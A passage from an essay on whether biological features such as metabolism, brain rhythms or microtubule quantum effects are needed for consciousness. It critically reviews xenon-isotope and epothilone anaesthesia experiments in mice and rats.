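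The proposal combines several biological functions, and machines can perform some of them. A patient can stay awake and talk to visitors while a ventilator breathes for her, a dialysis machine cleans her blood and a pump controls her blood sugar. So consciousness doesn't require the body to do all its own regulating. Seth can reply that her brain still predicts and responds to the state of her body, and that her cells still maintain themselves.

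Computers can make predictions, and a robot with a battery to protect could use them to regulate a real physical body. The remaining candidate is the cells themselves. Metabolism supplies the energy that neurons use to pump ions, and a person faints within seconds if the supply to the brain stops. But during those seconds the pumps need only energy from metabolism, and another source could in principle provide it. Metabolism also slowly replaces worn-out proteins, which is closer to what Seth means by self-production. If every cell in Maria's brain stopped replacing its proteins for one second while its energy supply continued, her neurons would presumably fire almost exactly as before, and she would still say "that hurt" if she burned her tongue. If she felt nothing during that second, her report would be false, and nothing in her brain would have detected the change. Self-production therefore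 looks like an idle property over short periods.

Seth could answer that organisms live over hours and years, so a one-second pause doesn't stop them from being alive. This is reasonable, but it makes metabolism a background condition for experience, more like a blood supply than like whatever makes pain differ from pleasure.

Metabolism may also matter because it shapes the brain's processing. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) discusses a proposal that the brain computes in a way that mixes discrete and continuous steps and reflects the need to save energy. A computational functionalist can count this as part of the computation, like the heat flow in McLean's example. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on life itself needs to show that a machine performing the same computation would still lack something consciousness requires.

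Seth thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. So he accepts something like the first of the two claims needed to rule out conscious machines, but not the second. If engineers made an artificial organism that maintained itself, his view would give them a reason to think it might be conscious.

### Godfrey-Smith and large-scale activity

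In a talk at New York University, Godfrey-Smith (2023) opposed the idea that some current AI systems may be about as good candidates for sentience as earthworms or flies. He thinks nervous systems are special and that biological properties probably matter to consciousness. Many animals, including flies, have the properties he has in mind, and he thinks an artificial system would need different hardware to be a candidate in the way that a fly is.

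Godfrey-Smith gives particular weight to large-scale patterns of activity. Besides sending signals from cell to cell, neurons produce rhythms that spread across much of the brain. A conventional computer can calculate these rhythms without producing them, so in his view it would lack something that even a fly has.

This proposal is more specific than an appeal to life, since researchers can record and disturb the rhythms. The rhythms also affect firing, because a neuron that receives many signals at the same moment is more likely to fire than one that receives them spread out. If each of Maria's neurons were replaced by a chip that produced the same currents at the same times, the rhythms would continue, although nothing in her head would be alive. So the view seems to be about a physical pattern that living tissue happens to produce. As with electromagnetic field theories, the question is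 then whether the pattern matters in itself or only through its effects on firing.

### Penrose, Hameroff and microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff look for consciousness inside the neuron, in its *microtubules*. These hollow tubes, made of a protein called tubulin, help a cell keep its shape and serve as tracks for carrying materials around it.

Penrose's starting point is mathematical. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose thinks that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't be a computation. The usual reply is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about the system, if there is one, that describes their own reasoning. Penrose concluded instead that the brain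 must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce. With Hameroff he developed the theory of *orchestrated objective reduction*, which works roughly like this:

1. Many tubulin molecules enter a quantum superposition, a state that combines two different arrangements of their mass.
2. Penrose thinks that such a state is unstable because the two arrangements curve space and time differently. It collapses into one of them by itself after a time of about τ ≈ ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the arrangements.
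3. Each collapse is a moment of experience, and its result affects how the neuron fires.

The more tubulin takes part, the larger E is and the sooner the collapse happens. E has to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules for a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of a rhythm that repeats 40 times a second.

If Penrose is right, no digital computer could do this work, even with unlimited memory, and a program that imitated Maria would eventually fail to do something she can do. This is a bolder claim about function than Cao's. It implies that microtubules affect what Maria can do, but it depends on new physics that nobody has confirmed. The known work of microtubules gives much less reason to think that they are special. Cells throughout the body have them, and a chip doesn't need them because it has no materials to carry.

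The main physical objection is *decoherence*. A superposition loses its quantum character when particles around it effectively measure it, and the brain is warm and wet. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, one ten-billionth of a millisecond. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) defend the theory in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They say Tegmark assumed the two arrangements were tens of nanometres apart, when the theory puts them only femtometres apart, about the width of an atomic nucleus. Hagan and others corrected this in 2002 and calculated that the superposition would last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

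The correction matters, but even the longest of these times is a tenth of a millisecond, 250 times too short for a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds. Proponents can choose a larger E and a faster collapse, but they then have to explain how one experience can consist of many short events. Khan and colleagues also cite experiments that found quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, including one in which anaesthetics dampened them. These experiments make it harder to say that the cell is too warm for quantum effects, but they concern how tubulin absorbs and emits light and don't show that microtubules hold the kind of superposition the theory needs.

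### Xenon with and without nuclear spin

Xenon gas hardly reacts with anything, but it works as an anaesthetic. It has nine stable isotopes, which are almost identical chemically. Two of them have *nuclear spin*, a quantum property that makes the nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. If anaesthetics work by disturbing a quantum process, spin might affect how well xenon anaesthetises an animal.

Li and colleagues tested this in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018). They gave each of four groups of 20 male mice a different xenon isotope. They also gave every mouse 0.5% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, because xenon is weak by itself. They then turned each mouse on its back. A mouse that doesn't turn itself over has lost its *righting reflex*, and researchers treat this loss as a sign of unconsciousness in rodents. The table gives the concentration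 of each isotope at which half the mice lost the reflex.

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane (measured) | Xenon needed alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |

The mice needed nearly 50% more of the xenon isotopes with spin than of those without. This is a large difference between nearly identical atoms, but the measured ranges overlap. The last column is less reliable than its published uncertainty suggests. The numbers fit the assumption that the two gases' effects add up and that isoflurane supplied about 78% of the total. If xenon supplied the other 22%, the dose of xenon needed alone is the measured dose divided by 0.22, or about 4.5 times as much. An uncertainty of 4 percentage points in the measured dose should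 then grow to about 18, but the published uncertainty is still 4.

Li and colleagues suggest that xenon with spin may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own anesthetic effect. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* describes several ordinary targets of xenon, including a potassium channel and the NMDA receptor, which helps neurons excite one another. In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, Wang and Ozturk (2026) suggest a less dramatic explanation, that spin affects how easily xenon reaches such targets. Many biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, and electrons with one direction of spin pass through them more easily than electrons with the other. A nucleus with spin interacts with its atom's electrons, so it might also affect how easily the atom passes through. This explanation doesn't need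 a long-lived quantum state spread across the brain.

An earlier explanation, in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, relies on pairs of electrons with linked spins. Wang and Ozturk object that there is no evidence that such pairs form where anaesthetics act. Their own model has a similar weakness, because they don't say which molecule does the filtering. They propose useful tests, such as checking whether isotopes with spin dissolve differently in oil or act differently on NMDA receptors in the laboratory. If the isotopes differed in these tests, consciousness would not be needed to explain the difference in mice.

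Researchers first need to establish whether the effect is real. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), which is sympathetic to quantum theories, qualifies its discussion of the effect with "if confirmed", and Wang and Ozturk still say that every interpretation, including theirs, depends on the effect being reproducible.

If it is, xenon would be a real counterpart to Maria's carbon-13 twin with the opposite result, because changing the isotope would change what the animal does. Nuclear spin would then have a causal role. But the results in mice would only show that spin affects how xenon works as a drug, not whether their brains use nuclear spin when there is no xenon in them.

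### Rats on epothilone B

Khan and colleagues tested more directly whether isoflurane causes unconsciousness by acting on microtubules. They used epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain and binds to microtubules. If isoflurane does work this way, a drug already bound to microtubules might interfere with it.

The researchers repeatedly put eight male rats into a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. After several sessions they injected the rats with epothilone B, then continued the sessions for up to 22 days. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the injection (p = 0.0016), a very large standardised effect size of 1.9, and seven of the eight took longer. The people doing the timing didn't know which injections contained the drug.

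However, every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so the rats may have become used to isoflurane. Assuming a rise of 2.5 seconds a day over 16 days, Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most about 40 seconds. Their other data suggest that it could explain more. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of sessions. When those rats resumed after a 41-day break, with sessions nearly as frequent as in the drug condition, their times rose by 4.5 seconds a day, which would be 72 seconds over 16 days.

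After the injection, the drugged rats' times also rose by 4.5 seconds each day. A single dose that stays at a steady level in the brain would be more likely to cause a jump than a continuing rise. The four undrugged rats were older and had been anaesthetised more in the past, so the comparison isn't exact, but it leaves real doubt about whether the drug had any effect. A group of rats on the same schedule without epothilone would have settled this.

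A later mouse experiment, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), did have such groups. Researchers gave 12 mice the related drug epothilone D every day for two weeks and gave 12 others salt water. The treated mice lost the reflex at a lower concentration of isoflurane, 0.75% instead of 0.97%, the opposite of what Khan and colleagues found. Paclitaxel, which stabilises microtubules as the epothilones do, made mice slightly more resistant. Vinblastine, which breaks microtubules down, made them more sensitive, as epothilone D did.

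The species, drug and doses differed from those in the rat experiment, so the mouse study was not a direct replication. Its control mice also received only salt water, without the alcohol used to dissolve the epothilone. Still, no simple rule about stabilising microtubules fits all these results. Michael Wiest, who led the work on rats, takes a more favourable view in *Conscious active inference II*, writing that a mouse study, apparently this one, "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. The study did find an interaction, but that is weak evidence for a theory that predicts only some change, in either direction.

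### Why changing anaesthesia isn't enough

Suppose a better experiment showed that epothilone B really does delay unconsciousness. Wellesley College's *Wellesley team’s new research on anesthesia unlocks important clues* presents the result as relevant to whether consciousness is quantum, partly because Wiest's group knows of no classical way to explain it. The group's own paper describes one. A drug on the microtubules could impair transport inside neurons, which could weaken their synapses and reduce activity across the brain. Khan and colleagues think this less likely because isoflurane's effect on synapses may be fully explained by other proteins, but they accept that their results are potentially consistent with classical models. (An earlier draft of their abstract said so too. A reviewer objected, and they replaced the sentence with one about quantum models.)

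The righting reflex is also an indirect measure. A rat that breathes more slowly takes in less isoflurane each minute, so it will take longer to lose the reflex regardless of what is happening in its microtubules.

Many other changes to an animal affect the same reflex. The mice in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4* lacked Ndufs4, a protein mitochondria use to supply the cell with energy. The mice in *Reduced Nav1.6 Sodium Channel Activity in Mice Increases In Vivo Sensitivity* had a tenth of the normal amount of a sodium channel that neurons use to fire.

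| What differed | Isoflurane needed by affected mice | Isoflurane needed by control mice |
|---|---|---|
| No Ndufs4 | 0.44% | 1.23% |
| Little of the sodium channel | 0.74% | 1.2% |
| Vinblastine | 0.74% | 0.98% |
| Epothilone D | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Morphine | 1.16% | 0.97% |

The largest effect in the table comes from a mitochondrial protein involved in producing energy. Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues (2025), in *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, add a calcium channel to the list of isoflurane's targets. These effects probably arise because anaesthetics stop the brain working normally, and anything that helps it work can affect how much anaesthetic this takes. If a change in sensitivity to isoflurane instead showed that a structure was the seat of experience, mitochondria, sodium channels and calcium channels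 would all qualify, and mitochondria would be the strongest candidate.

A drug that delays unconsciousness therefore supports the claim that its target has some function in the brain. To show that the target matters apart from that function, researchers would have to separate the two, for example by giving neurons some other means of doing whatever microtubules do. If the rat then lost its righting reflex at the usual time and otherwise behaved normally, microtubules would be like the fluid in Block's hydraulic computer, which is necessary in that machine but could be replaced in a different one. Someone who believes consciousness requires microtubules could still say that the rat felt nothing, and the reflex test could not rule this out.

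As a different test, Khan and colleagues suggest shining light on the brains of living animals and looking for a signal from vibrating microtubules that weakens under anaesthesia. Such a signal would be good evidence that anaesthetics reach microtubules in a working brain and change their physical state. But neuronal firing, blood flow and energy use also change under anaesthesia, so the signal would suggest a special role for microtubules only if it predicted the loss of consciousness better than those changes do.
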